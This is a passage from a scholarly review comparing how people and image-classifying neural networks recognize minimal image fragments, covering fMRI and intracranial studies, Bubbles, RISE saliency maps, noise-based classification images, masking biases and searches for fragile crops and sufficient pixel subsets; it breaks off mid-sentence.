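A minimal image and its sub-minimal image look alike but differ greatly in how often people recognize them, so comparing them can help separate the brain's response to an image from its response to recognizing something. In *Minimal Recognizable Configurations Elicit Category-selective Responses in Higher Order Visual Cortex*, Holzinger, Ullman and colleagues (2019) scanned 18 people with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The participants saw fragments of faces, objects and places, as well as scrambled images, and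 pressed a button to show whether they recognized each one.

Areas that specialize in faces or objects responded more strongly to minimal images than to sub-minimal ones, whatever the fragments showed. Areas that specialize in places did so only for fragments of places. Early visual cortex, which handles simple features such as edges, did not respond reliably differently to either kind of fragment than to scrambled images. However, when Holzinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of fragment directly, early visual cortex responded slightly more to minimal images of objects than to sub-minimal ones. They attributed this to simple features, which is plausible, but it means that the pairs were not perfectly matched for the early stages of vision.

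The scans show where activity changes with recognition, but functional MRI is too slow to show whether the change helps to produce recognition or follows from it. Casile, Cordier and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*, recorded brain activity with much finer timing in 12 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw each fragment for one second and then named it. The researchers found the point at which each patient stopped recognizing each picture, so they could compare fragments that the same person did and did not recognize.

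The patients' recognition fell by 87 percentage points from minimal to sub-minimal images. Casile and colleagues describe this as similar to a 71-point drop in the general population, but that drop was measured on the specially selected pairs. The 57-point average from the full search would have been a better comparison, although the two experiments defined their fragments differently.

The electrodes that distinguished minimal from sub-minimal images were mostly in the temporal lobe, which contains areas for recognizing objects, and in the frontal lobe. The difference typically appeared about a third of a second after the image did. Casile and colleagues also estimated the influence of one area on another by testing how well past activity in the first predicted activity in the second. With minimal images, the influence was at first stronger from the frontal to the temporal lobe, typically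 from about 0.1 seconds, and then stronger in the opposite direction from about 0.3 seconds. With sub-minimal images, they found an influence only from the temporal to the frontal lobe.

This fits the top-down hypothesis better than a purely feed-forward account, but the evidence is limited. The analysis of direction used six patients, and activity in one area can predict activity in another because both respond to a third. The patients also saw each minimal image ten times, always after its sub-minimal version. On later showings, the frontal lobe might have been supplying a remembered answer instead of helping to recognize the image.

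At the end of each block, after seeing the minimal images and the whole pictures, the patients saw the sub-minimal images again. Their recognition of these fragments rose by 78 percentage points, almost to the level of the minimal images. The brain's response to the fragments also changed, mainly in the temporal lobe and hardly at all in the frontal lobe. So the frontal response is apparently not always needed to recognize a poor fragment, and may matter mostly when the picture is unfamiliar.

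The improvement also affects what we can learn from sub-minimal images about the evidence people use. The fragments had not changed, so they must have contained enough information from the start to remind the patients of the right object. If people stop recognizing a suit when a cut removes the edge of the tie, the edge was necessary only for those who had not seen the rest of the picture.

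## Random masks and added noise applied to neural networks, 2013 to 2021

Computer scientists also used random openings and added noise, first to learn from people and later to examine neural networks.

### A game of buying bubbles

A program that has only about 30 pictures of each class struggles to tell very similar classes apart, such as two species of woodpecker, because it can easily pick up irrelevant details. In *Fine-Grained Crowdsourcing for Fine-Grained Recognition*, Deng, Krause and Fei-Fei (2013) had people find the relevant details by playing a computer game called Bubbles, after the 2001 method.

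The player first saw example pictures of two bird species. A new picture then appeared in grey, so blurred that only the outline of the bird was visible, and the player had to say which species it was. Clicking on the picture revealed a small circle in full detail. A right answer could earn 100 points and a wrong one lost 300, so answering was worthwhile only if the player was more than 75% sure. The reward also shrank as the player revealed more, typically reaching zero once about 30% of the box around the bird was revealed. Players could skip a picture without penalty.

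The players chose where to put the circles, whereas the openings in the 2001 experiments were placed at random. Letting players choose saves a lot of trials, but a circle only shows where a player expected to find a difference.

Deng and colleagues recruited 275 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played 90,659 rounds. They were right in 71% of the rounds, wrong in 14% and skipped the rest. In over 90% of the successful rounds, they revealed less than a tenth of the box. The parts they revealed depended on the comparison. To tell a common tern from a herring gull, they often revealed the black patch on the tern's head. To tell a common tern from an Arctic tern, they revealed that patch less often, because the two species differ in the tip of the beak and the length of the tail.

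The researchers then turned each circle into a detector that searched new pictures for a patch with similar edges and colours in roughly the same place. They trained a simple classifier, not a neural network, on the detectors' results.

| | Players' circles | Random circles | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 species (average precision) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 200 species (accuracy) | 32.8% | 26.5% | 26.7% |

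The comparison with random circles is the most convincing, because everything else about the classifier stayed the same. It shows that the players had found places that distinguish the species, though people may not look for the same details when the whole bird is sharp. Players had often needed several circles together, but the classifier treated each one separately, and Deng and colleagues trace some of its mistakes to this limitation, which bubbles images share.

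### RISE and the bubbles image

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used random masks to explain the answers of neural networks. The method, also called RISE, multiplies one image by thousands of random masks and records the probability that the network gives to a chosen class for each masked image. A place in the image gets a high score if the probability tends to be high when that place is visible. The researcher needs only the network's outputs.

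Let I be the image, M a random mask of ones and zeros, and f(I × M) the probability that the network assigns to the class when given the masked image.

1. The score of a place x is the expected output when x is visible:

   S(x) = E[f(I × M), given that M(x) = 1]

2. Multiplying the output by M(x) removes every mask that hides x. Dividing by the average of M(x) corrects for how often x is visible:

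   S(x) = E[f(I × M) · M(x)] ÷ E[M(x)]

3. Nobody can try every possible mask, so the researcher estimates the top of the fraction from N random ones:

   S(x) ≈ Σ f(I × M<sub>i</sub>) M<sub>i</sub>(x) ÷ (N · E[M(x)])

If we replace the probability with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the numerator becomes the sum of M(x) over the correct trials, as in the bubbles image. The denominator of the bubbles image is the sum of M(x) over all trials, and N · E[M(x)] is the expected value of that sum. The two formulas therefore differ only in whether the researcher divides by how much each place was actually visible or by how much it was expected to be.

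This makes a small difference in practice. If a network gave a probability of 0.5 whatever the mask, the Bubbles formula would give every place a score of exactly 0.5. RISE would give slightly higher scores to places that happened to be visible more often, and with 8,000 masks the scores would typically vary by a little under 1%. Dividing by how often each place was actually visible would remove this variation.

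*Explaining by Removing* (2020) likewise describes RISE as the average prediction when a pixel is included. This description leaves out the smoothing that gives some mask values between 0 and 1. With smoothed masks, both formulas give weighted averages.

Petsiuk and colleagues may well have arrived at the formula independently. They derive the score from first principles, and none of the 33 works they cite is about Bubbles. Some computer vision researchers did know of the 2001 method, though, since Deng and colleagues had already cited it.

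### What differs in practice

| | Bubbles with faces (2001) | RISE (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | many faces, one map per task | one image, one map per class |
| Answer | right or wrong | probability of the class |
| Visible area | adjusted to aim for 75% correct | half the image on average |
| Openings | round, soft-edged, separate for five levels of detail | random cells of a 7-by-7 grid, smoothed and shifted |
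| Hidden parts | mid-grey | zero |
| Trials | 7,500 per task, from 15 people | 4,000 or 8,000 per image, depending on the network |

Averaging over many pictures works for faces because the eyes and mouth are always in about the same places. RISE makes a separate map for each photograph, so it can help explain a particular mistake. In one photograph of sheep, ResNet50 detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" was highest on the only black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

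Using probabilities instead of right or wrong answers can reveal weaker evidence. Suppose that a photograph of an eagle has only two regions, the beak and the sky, and that the four possible masks are equally common:

| Visible | Probability of "eagle" | Labelled "eagle"? |
|---|---|---|
| Beak and sky | 0.9 | yes |
| Beak only | 0.8 | yes |
| Sky only | 0.2 | no |
| Neither | 0.1 | no |

The average probability is 0.5. It is 0.85 when the beak is visible and 0.55 when the sky is, so the sky helps a little. If the researcher counts only the labels, the beak scores 1 and the sky scores 0.5, the same as the average, so the sky seems to make no difference. This is less of a problem with people, because they don't always give the same answer to the same picture, so even weak evidence can change how often they are right.

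RISE's fixed visible area is a disadvantage. If a network rarely recognizes an object with half the picture hidden, most masks give a probability near zero, and the map depends on the few that don't. Bubbles experimenters avoid this by adding openings when the task is too hard.

The grid greatly reduces the number of possible masks. Hiding each pixel of a 224-by-224 image independently would allow 2<sup>50,176</sup> different masks, but a 7-by-7 grid allows only 2<sup>49</sup>, or about 560 trillion, before shifting. The grid also avoids scattered single-pixel changes, which can affect a network's output erratically. But each cell is 32 pixels wide, so the map cannot show fine detail.

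Even with a grid, a map made from too few masks is mostly noise. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather models, compared maps made from independent sets of masks. Their average correlation was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. Both figures fit the formula N ÷ (N + 480), where N is the number of masks. By that formula, the correlation would be about 0.94 with 8,000 masks. The tests covered only nine cases, and a photograph classifier could need more masks or fewer.

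Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE's maps by hiding the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how quickly the network's class probability fell. They also did the reverse, restoring pixels to a blurred copy of the image. With ResNet50, the average probability as pixels were hidden was 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. As pixels were restored, it was 0.727 for RISE, 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, where higher is better. The margins are modest, and the tests may favour RISE slightly because RISE also scores pixels by the network's response to partly hidden images.

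### RISE and a linear observer

Murray and Gold had worked out what Bubbles recovers from a linear observer, and there is a similar result for RISE. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows that for the last layer of a network, which is linear, the RISE score is the gradient times the input, apart from constants. The gradient is how much the output changes when the input increases slightly, which for a linear observer is simply the weight. If hidden pixels take on a fill colour of brightness c, the score for a linear observer is

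S(x) = constant + (1 − p) · T(x) · (I(x) − c)

where p is the share of the image that is visible on average, T(x) is the observer's weight at x and I(x) is the brightness of the image there.

The Bubbles formula multiplies the weight by the difference between the two signals, while RISE multiplies it by the difference between the image and the fill. A bright spot that eagles and hawks share would be missing from a bubbles image, but it could stand out in a RISE map for "eagle" if the observer gives weight to it, because revealing the spot raises the output. RISE shows what supports a label in one image, which is not always what distinguishes that label from the alternatives.

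### Digits in a million noise images

Borji and Lin used noise instead of masks. They trained a small convolutional network to recognize handwritten digits, which it did with 99.2% accuracy. They then had it label a million images of pure noise and averaged the images for each label, much as Gosselin and Schyns had done with people looking for an S. The network labelled most of the noise "8", but the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize as digits.

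To measure how much information the averages contained, the researchers used them as templates. They multiplied each test digit by each of the ten averages, pixel by pixel, and chose the average with the highest total. They did the same with logistic regression, a simple classifier with one set of weights per digit, which makes it close to a linear observer.

| Templates | Accuracy on test digits |
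|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Averages of real digits | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The averages from logistic regression did not look like digits. Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may therefore extract features in a more human way. One reason to be sceptical is that the unrecognizable averages were nearly twice as accurate. The network was right 99.2% of the time, so one template per digit describes very little of what it does. Even for logistic regression, a million trials recovered the templates only partly, perhaps because the theory of classification images covers two possible answers, not ten.

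The results were weaker for photographs. With small colour pictures in ten classes, the averages did not look like the objects, and their accuracy was 23.7%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best set of averages classified 90 of 50,000 pictures correctly (0.18%), while guessing would get about 50. ResNet152, the network that produced this result, assigned none of the noise images to 564 of the classes, so those classes had no average. To save time, Borji and Lin had used noise images of 32 by 32 pixels, although the network had learned from images of 224 by 224, and larger ones might have worked better.

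The digit shapes began to appear after about 10,000 noise images. Borji and Lin made them clearer by building the noise from wave patterns found in real digits, which raised the accuracy from 25.8% to 35.5%. Some of the resemblance to digits then comes from the stimuli, as in the social psychologists' experiments that start from an average face. For the small colour pictures, the same approach reduced the accuracy from 23.7% to 21.7%.

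Borji and Lin's best evidence comes from a network they had tampered with. They put a small cross in the top-left corner of half the zeros in the training set and labelled those zeros "1". The trained network still did well on ordinary digits, but it classified every zero with a cross as a "1". When they computed its classification images from noise, a strong spot appeared where the cross had been. They already knew that the network used this corner, so the test did not depend on whether the map looked sensible. Masking an ordinary zero could not have revealed the cross, because the image did not contain one.

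In 2021, researchers turned both kinds of noise into a general method for examining classifiers. They multiplied a classifier's inputs by bubbles or added noise to them, then used reverse correlation to recover discriminative information (the parts of the input that have the most weight in the decision) and represented information (the features most typical of each class). They tried the method on a convolutional network that recognized written numbers and on two older kinds of classifier, a support vector machine that distinguished speech from music and a random forest that identified sleep stages from neurophysiological recordings.

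This is close to the distinction Gosselin and Schyns made between potent and represented information. The researchers found the results easy to interpret for all three classifiers, and their method matched leading explanation methods on the convolutional network. Ease of interpretation is weaker evidence than finding a planted cross, but the study showed that neither the classifier nor the input has to be visual.

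### When the mask becomes evidence

Networks usually learn from complete photographs, so a half-hidden one may be unlike anything in their training data. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network may label an image "balloon" if the visible part happens to be an oval on a plain background.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how serious the problem can be by blacking out small squares in photographs and giving the results to ResNet50. The network labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares they hid. With half the squares hidden, it overused a few labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", across the set of photographs. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers hid the least relevant squares first.

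This doesn't necessarily ruin a RISE map. If masking lowers the probability of "flatworm" by about the same amount wherever the mask falls, the order of the scores stays the same. The map is misleading if the drop depends on the place, for example if black squares look more like a crossword against a pale background than a dark one. RISE's smoothed masks may also cause less trouble than the hard-edged squares that Jain and colleagues tested.

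The problem also affects medical images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly labelled "tumor". When they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking made the network answer "healthy" more often.

They measure this bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer with and without masks. If p is the share of complete images that the network assigns to a class and q is the share of masked images, the bias is the sum of q · ln(q/p) over all classes. For example, if a network answers "tumor" for 50% of complete scans but 20% of masked ones, and "healthy" for the rest, the bias is 0.2 · ln(0.4) + 0.8 · ln(1.6), or about 0.19. A bias of zero does not prove that masking is harmless, because the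 totals would also stay the same if masking changed ten answers from "tumor" to "healthy" and ten others from "healthy" to "tumor".

The problem resembles Murray and Gold's objection that people may use different evidence when they see only fragments. But people can change how they do the task and learn from thousands of trials, whereas a network's weights stay the same throughout the test. The network could still switch evidence, relying on the feathers only when the beak is hidden, as the fallback observer does.

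People also usually understand that a mask is covering the picture, so a person who fails to recognize a flatworm through the holes is still unlikely to call it a crossword puzzle. An image classifier has to choose from its list of classes, and the edges of the mask affect that choice along with the rest of the image.

Researchers can change a network in ways they cannot change a person. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet50 on images with half the squares missing, and masks then disrupted it much less. They also used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and can process any subset of them. Leaving out patches, instead of painting them black, mostly preserved its answers. Sridhar and colleagues fitted a simple correction to the outputs of an unchanged network, which often reduced the bias more than retraining did. After retraining or correction, however,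 the resulting map describes the altered network and not necessarily the original.

Murray and Gold's gentle mask, which changes each pixel's contrast by only about a tenth, is also more practical with networks than with people. A network usually gives the same probability each time it processes the same image, so even tiny effects are measurable. But a gentle mask could miss evidence that a harsher one reveals. If the beak alone is enough for a probability near 1, slightly dimming the feathers would hardly change that probability.

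### Changing the fill colour or the network

The colour of the hidden parts can change a map even for a linear observer, which has no notion of a familiar image. Suppose that a dark pixel, with a brightness of 20 out of 100, supports the label "eagle". The observer's weight there is −1, so extra brightness counts against "eagle". If half the image is visible on average, the formula above gives these contributions to the score:

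| Fill colour | Brightness of fill | Contribution of the dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −10 |
| Mid-grey | 50 | +15 |
| White | 100 | +40 |

The pixel seems to count against "eagle" when the fill is black, because uncovering it makes the picture brighter, and to support "eagle" when the fill is grey or white. None of these answers is wrong, because each compares the pixel with a different fill colour.

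Real networks can be very sensitive to the colour used to fill masked regions. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the highest-scoring regions. For ResNet50, the maps agreed barely more than random ones.

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, looked for small sets of pixels that were enough for a network to give its original label. For a photograph of an ibex, they tried four fills for the hidden pixels and got four different sets. The network labelled all of them "ibex", but none contained any part of the animal. Across three networks and three collections of photographs, no fill was consistently the best. The researchers instead switched off the parts of the network that would process the hidden pixels, so that they didn't need a fill. The sets from ordinary masks usually overlapped much more with each other than with the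 sets found this way, which suggests that ordinary masks have a common effect whatever their colour.

Neither study tested RISE. RISE averages its scores over thousands of masks, so they may be less sensitive to the fill than a search for one small set of pixels, which can succeed through a single chance combination. But the dark pixel example shows that averaging cannot completely remove the fill's effect.

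How well an explanation method works also depends on the network. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photographs. They checked how often the highest point of each map was inside a box around the object. For RISE, this ranged from 68% on two transformers to 92% on another transformer, with ResNet50 at 82%. A random point would be inside the box about 60% of the time, so the lowest scores are only about 8 points above chance. The ranking of the methods also changed from network to network, with an average correlation of only 0.35, so a method that does well on one network may do badly on another.

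When Nishankar and colleagues changed the images slightly, the RISE maps changed relatively little on all eight networks, while the Grad-CAM maps were stable on some networks and very unstable on others. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also found RISE among the most robust methods, on both convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

A map can be stable but wrong, and a correct map can have its highest point outside the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes a car partly by the road. A correct map should include the road, but a test that rewards only points on the car would count the road as an error.

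## The smallest fragments networks can recognize, 2019 to 2021

In 2016, Ullman and colleagues tested models only on fragments that had been critical for people. From 2019, other researchers looked for the fragments that were critical for networks. They mostly tested the standard convolutional networks of the time, so their figures don't describe later networks.

### Classifying every square in a photograph

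Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, did not need the shortcuts of a search with people, because a network can classify thousands of crops a minute. Their search has two steps:

1. Choose a crop size and have the network classify every square of that size in the photograph. Mark each square as right or wrong, which gives a correctness map.
2. Compare each crop with others that are almost identical. A "shift" moves the crop by one pixel, and a "shrink" makes its sides two pixels shorter without going outside the original crop.

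If the tiny change makes a right answer wrong, or a wrong answer right, the crop is a fragile recognition image. It is "loose" if at least one of the possible shifts or shrinks has this effect, and "strict" if all of them do. A crop that is strict for shrinks is the closest equivalent of a human minimal image, which people stop recognizing if it is reduced in any way. The match is not exact, because the network gets about half of the fragile images wrong at first and right after the change.

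The researchers ran the search on 500 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, three leading designs of the mid-2010s. They counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's five most probable classes. ResNet was the most fragile. When the crop was a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, almost 8% of crops were fragile under the loose definition, and about 0.4% changed from right to wrong or back under the strict one. When the crop was 80% as wide, almost 2% were still fragile under the loose definition.

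A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels contains about 128,000 crops of the smaller size, so at these rates it would have about 10,000 loose fragile images and 500 strict ones. The 2016 search found about 15 minimal images per picture, but it tested only about 355 patches of each, so the raw counts are weak evidence of whether people or networks are more fragile.

Some fragile images are also unavoidable. If a network gets some crops right and others wrong, the map must have a border between the two kinds, and the crops along it are fragile. If the network recognized the object in just one round area, 200 pixels across, the crops on either side of the border would make up roughly 1% of the total. A rate of 8% requires a much longer border, so the areas where the network recognizes the object must be ragged or numerous.

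A flip can also reflect a trivial change, since the correct class only has to fall from fifth place to sixth. But Srivastava and colleagues also mapped the probability of the correct class and found that it often dropped sharply between crops only a pixel or two apart.

### Training and pooling help only a little

The researchers then tried to make a small network less fragile. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. Adding crops to the training pictures reduced the number of fragile images, and so did standard techniques that stop a network from memorizing its training set. For crops 12 pixels wide, each approach removed more than 12% of the fragile images, but many remained.

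*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) had already reported a possible explanation, which is that networks can give very different outputs when a pattern moves by a single pixel. A pooling layer should reduce this sensitivity because it keeps only each filter's strongest response within an area and discards the exact position. Srivastava and colleagues moved a 12-pixel picture around on a black background and found that one-pixel moves changed the network's answer 75% of the time with small pooling areas and 10% with the largest.

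Pooling did much less for fragile images. Even with the largest pooling area, about 65% of 12-pixel crops changed their label after a one-pixel shift, only about 10% fewer than before. Moving a picture on a black background leaves all of its pixels visible, but moving a crop removes a strip of pixels on one side and adds a strip on the other. The added strip can contain new evidence, so the label could change even if the network were completely insensitive to position.

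Later networks also showed this sensitivity. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera, which shifts the image and brings new pixels into view. A shift of one pixel significantly changed how leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2 represented about 40% of the test images. When Shifman and Weiss applied a method they propose, they could fool such models on less than 5% of images, and accuracy fell by about 1%.

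### What people make of the network's crops

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the slight reductions in a crop that make a network fail also make people fail. They took 40 pairs of crops from their ImageNet search in which the network classified one crop correctly and the slightly smaller one incorrectly. Separate groups of 20 people saw the two crops and chose from ten broad categories, such as "dog" or "boat". The share of people who answered correctly differed between the two crops by an average of 14.5 percentage points, while the network's confidence differed by 56.

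The 14.5-point figure for people may be mostly chance. If 80% of all people could recognize each crop, two groups of 20 would still differ by about 10 points on average. So if 14.5 is the average size of the differences, regardless of direction, the change barely affected people. If it is the average drop from the first crop to the second, the effect is real but small. Either way, people were much less sensitive than the network to these changes.

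The researchers also ran their search on six pictures from the 2016 study and compared crops of about the same size. People had an average of 5.3 minimal images per picture and the network had 13.4. The two sets of locations overlapped by less than 6% in every picture, where 100% would mean they were identical. On the eagle, the human minimal images were centred on parts such as the head and wing, while the network's fragile images contained mostly background.

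The low overlap is partly a result of the measure, which divides the number of locations marked on both maps by the number marked on either. If each map marks the centres of the crops, the overlap could hardly have exceeded 40% on average, because 5.3 is only 40% of 13.4. The search with people also moved in steps of 20%, so it skipped most of the positions that the network's search covered. A human minimal image a few pixels away from one of the network's would count as no overlap. The eagle is better evidence of a real difference, because a small shift in position would not explain why one crop shows a wing and the other shows background.

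### A search like the human one

The search for fragile images still differed from the search with people, which had cut away a fifth at a time. In 2021, Funke, Borowski and colleagues came closer to the original procedure in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They tested BagNet-33, a version of ResNet50 that collects evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels and cannot relate parts that are further apart. They chose it because it can handle very small images.

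The researchers began with the whole picture. If the network gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.5, they tried the same crops and reductions in resolution as in 2016. They continued from the version with the highest probability and stopped when every version was below 0.5. The last picture at or above 0.5 was the network's minimal image, and the gap was the difference in probability between it and its highest-scoring descendant.

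On the 2016 pictures, the average gap was 0.99, whereas the 2016 models had an average gap of only 0.14 on the fragments chosen for people. For the pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step.

The figure of 0.99 comes from very few pictures. The eye had no suitable class in ImageNet, and the network reached 0.5 on only three of the other nine pictures, even though the researchers accepted several classes for some of them, such as ten kinds of vehicle for the car. The researchers also searched 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the network reached 0.5 on about 60% of them. They again found large gaps, which is better evidence that the result is not limited to three pictures.

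### Does this overturn the 2016 conclusion?

The 2016 study had concluded that people use features and processes critical for recognition that the models lacked. Funke and colleagues disagree. They argue that networks are also sensitive to small changes in small crops, and differ from people only in which crops and features matter. They point out that people did badly on the crops that Srivastava and colleagues had selected with a network, yet nobody would conclude that people lack features critical for recognition. They also argue that networks recognize objects well, so whatever networks lack can't be critical.

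The result refutes the idea that networks always lose recognition gradually. BagNet-33 also undermines the inference from a sharp drop in recognition to a particular kind of processing. It is a feed-forward network that cannot check how distant parts fit together, but its recognition still collapses in one step. Evidence for a top-down stage in people therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the long viewing times they need.

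But the network's gap of 0.99 isn't directly comparable to the human gap. The human gap is a drop in the share of about 30 people who recognize a fragment, so it can be large only if most of them fail at the same step. The network's gap is a drop in one network's confidence. A single person who said "horse" to one fragment and "no idea" to the next would also have a gap of 1. A fairer comparison would test many separately trained networks and count how many recognize each fragment. If they failed at different steps, their joint gap would be small even if each network had a gap of 0.99.

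The comparison with people who see a network's crops is also only partly fair, because people had no practice with those crops, while the 2016 models had a gap of only 0.20 even after training on patches. The models' poor performance is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of a missing ability than people's would be, though the number of training examples could also explain the models' performance.

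The argument from the networks' success works for whole photographs. If a network can classify an eagle from its background, it doesn't need the beak, which people use. But this does not show that a network could recognize a human minimal image without the details people use, since most other cues have been cut away. Ullman and colleagues overstated their claim if by "critical for recognition" they meant recognition in general. Their narrower finding, that the models of 2016 did not respond to the changes that mattered to people, still holds.

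### The same drop can give different gaps

These studies all report a "recognition gap", but they compute it in different ways:

| Study and observer | What drops | Which pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 search, people | share of people who name the object | each minimal image and its worst descendant | 0.57 |
| 2016 comparison, people | share of people who name the object | selected pairs with high and low recognition | 0.71 |
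| 2016 comparison, models trained on whole objects | share of fragments that score above a threshold | the same pairs, chosen for people | 0.14 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, network | confidence in the correct class | fragile images and slightly smaller crops | 0.56 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, people | share of people who choose the right category | the same pairs, chosen for the network | 0.145 |
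| Funke and colleagues, network | probability of the correct class | each minimal image and its best descendant | 0.99 |

Suppose an observer recognizes a patch with probability 0.80 and its five descendants with probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. The gap is 0.70 when measured against the worst descendant and 0.35 when measured against the best. If the researcher counts the share of fragments above a threshold of 0.5, the patch passes and all its descendants fail, so the gap is 1. Funke and colleagues made their test harder by using the best descendant, and their result would have been at least as large with the 2016 definition.

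Counting fragments above a threshold can exaggerate a difference or hide it. If the threshold is 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete failure, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 isn't counted. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes a search with no probability threshold. The search repeatedly cuts a picture to 75% of its height and width until the network's label is wrong. With this yes-or-no criterion, the gap would always be 1, so the useful measurement is how many times the picture can be cut before the network mislabels it.

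The choice of pairs matters even more than the formula. If a search uses an observer's own threshold, it stops only where that observer goes from above 0.5 to below it, so the gap must be positive. On pairs chosen for another observer, the gap can be zero or negative. The 2016 comparison was stricter, using only minimal images that more than 65% of people recognized and sub-minimal images that fewer than 20% did, so every human gap had to be more than 0.45.

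The search also tends to stop at an observer's steepest drop, if there is one, because a steep drop is likely to be what crosses the threshold. In this invented example, a person and two networks see the same picture after each of four cuts:

| Probability of recognition | Whole | 1 cut | 2 cuts | 3 cuts | 4 cuts | Gap at own threshold | Gap on the person's pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
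| Person | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sharp network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Gradual network | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The person's threshold lies between the second and third cuts. On that pair, the sharp network seems less sensitive than the gradual one, although its recognition drops as suddenly as the person's, one cut later. The gradual network's gap is small even at its own threshold. Choosing pairs at the threshold therefore favours a large gap but cannot produce one if recognition declines slowly.

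Some later work still chooses fragments based on what people can recognize. In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) report that people's recognition of video crops dropped sharply while a model's declined more gradually. But the crops were minimal for people, so the model could have sharp drops on other crops.

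If people and these networks both show sharp drops in recognition, they still differ in where the drops occur and how small a change can cause them. Cutting two pixels from the sides of a crop 300 pixels wide removes just over 1% of it, yet this was sometimes enough to change ResNet's answer while most of the photograph was still visible. Tiny changes can also affect people. Recolouring at most four pixels halved their recognition of one minimal image, but that image contained almost no other evidence they could use. Nobody had searched large crops for changes that have this effect on people, and the test with 40 pairs covered only changes that affected a network's answer.

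### Removing one pixel at a time

A crop is always a rectangle, so it can't separate an eagle's beak from the sky around it. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a search that can keep any combination of pixels. It looks for a sufficient input subset, which is a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence above a chosen threshold when all the other pixels are hidden. To hide a pixel, they replace it with its average value across the dataset. The search works like this:

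1. Start with the whole image. Try hiding each visible pixel in turn, and permanently hide the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest. Repeat until no pixels are left, and record the order.
2. Start again with everything hidden. Restore the pixels in reverse order, beginning with the last one to go, until the confidence reaches the threshold. The restored pixels are the first sufficient subset.
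3. Hide that subset and repeat both steps on the remaining pixels. Stop when the pixels that remain cannot reach the threshold even together.

As an example, take a photograph of an eagle with only three regions, and a threshold of 0.7:

| Visible | Probability of "eagle" |
|---|---|
| Beak, feathers and sky | 0.95 |
| Beak and feathers | 0.92 |
| Beak and sky | 0.85 |
| Feathers and sky | 0.75 |
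| Beak | 0.80 |
| Feathers | 0.72 |
| Sky | 0.10 |

The search first hides the sky, because that leaves the highest probability, 0.92. It then hides the feathers and finally the beak. Next it restores the parts in reverse order, starting with the beak. The beak alone gives a probability of 0.80, so it is the first subset. With the beak hidden, the feathers and sky together give 0.75, and a second round shows that the feathers alone are enough. The sky alone gives only 0.10, so the search ends with two subsets.

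If a network had needed both the beak and the feathers, the search would have found one subset containing both. The search can therefore show whether either feature is enough alone or both are needed together. Like Bubbles, however, it cannot show whether the network still uses the feathers when the beak is visible.

The first step continues to the end, even after the confidence falls below the threshold, because the confidence can recover as more pixels disappear. The resulting subset is minimal only in the sense that hiding any one of its pixels takes the confidence below the threshold. Hiding two or more at once might not, and the search could miss a smaller subset made of quite different pixels.

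Carter and colleagues used the method to compare two networks that recognized handwritten digits about equally well. For the digit 4, a convolutional network relied on short, connected strokes that covered a small part of the digit, while a simpler network without convolution relied on pixels spread throughout the digit. A subset of pixels sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other.

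### Confident on 5% of the pixels

The same four researchers then applied the method to photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020). They define overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They tested three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For pictures that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the average sufficient subset still produced 99% confidence with only 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels, and most of these subsets looked like scattered dots.

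The researchers also kept the 5% of pixels that had survived longest in each picture and blacked out the rest. The networks classified these remnants almost as accurately as the full pictures (94.8% against 95.2% for ResNet18) and with slightly more confidence. Four people looked at similar remnants of 100 pictures, with larger shares of the pixels shown later:
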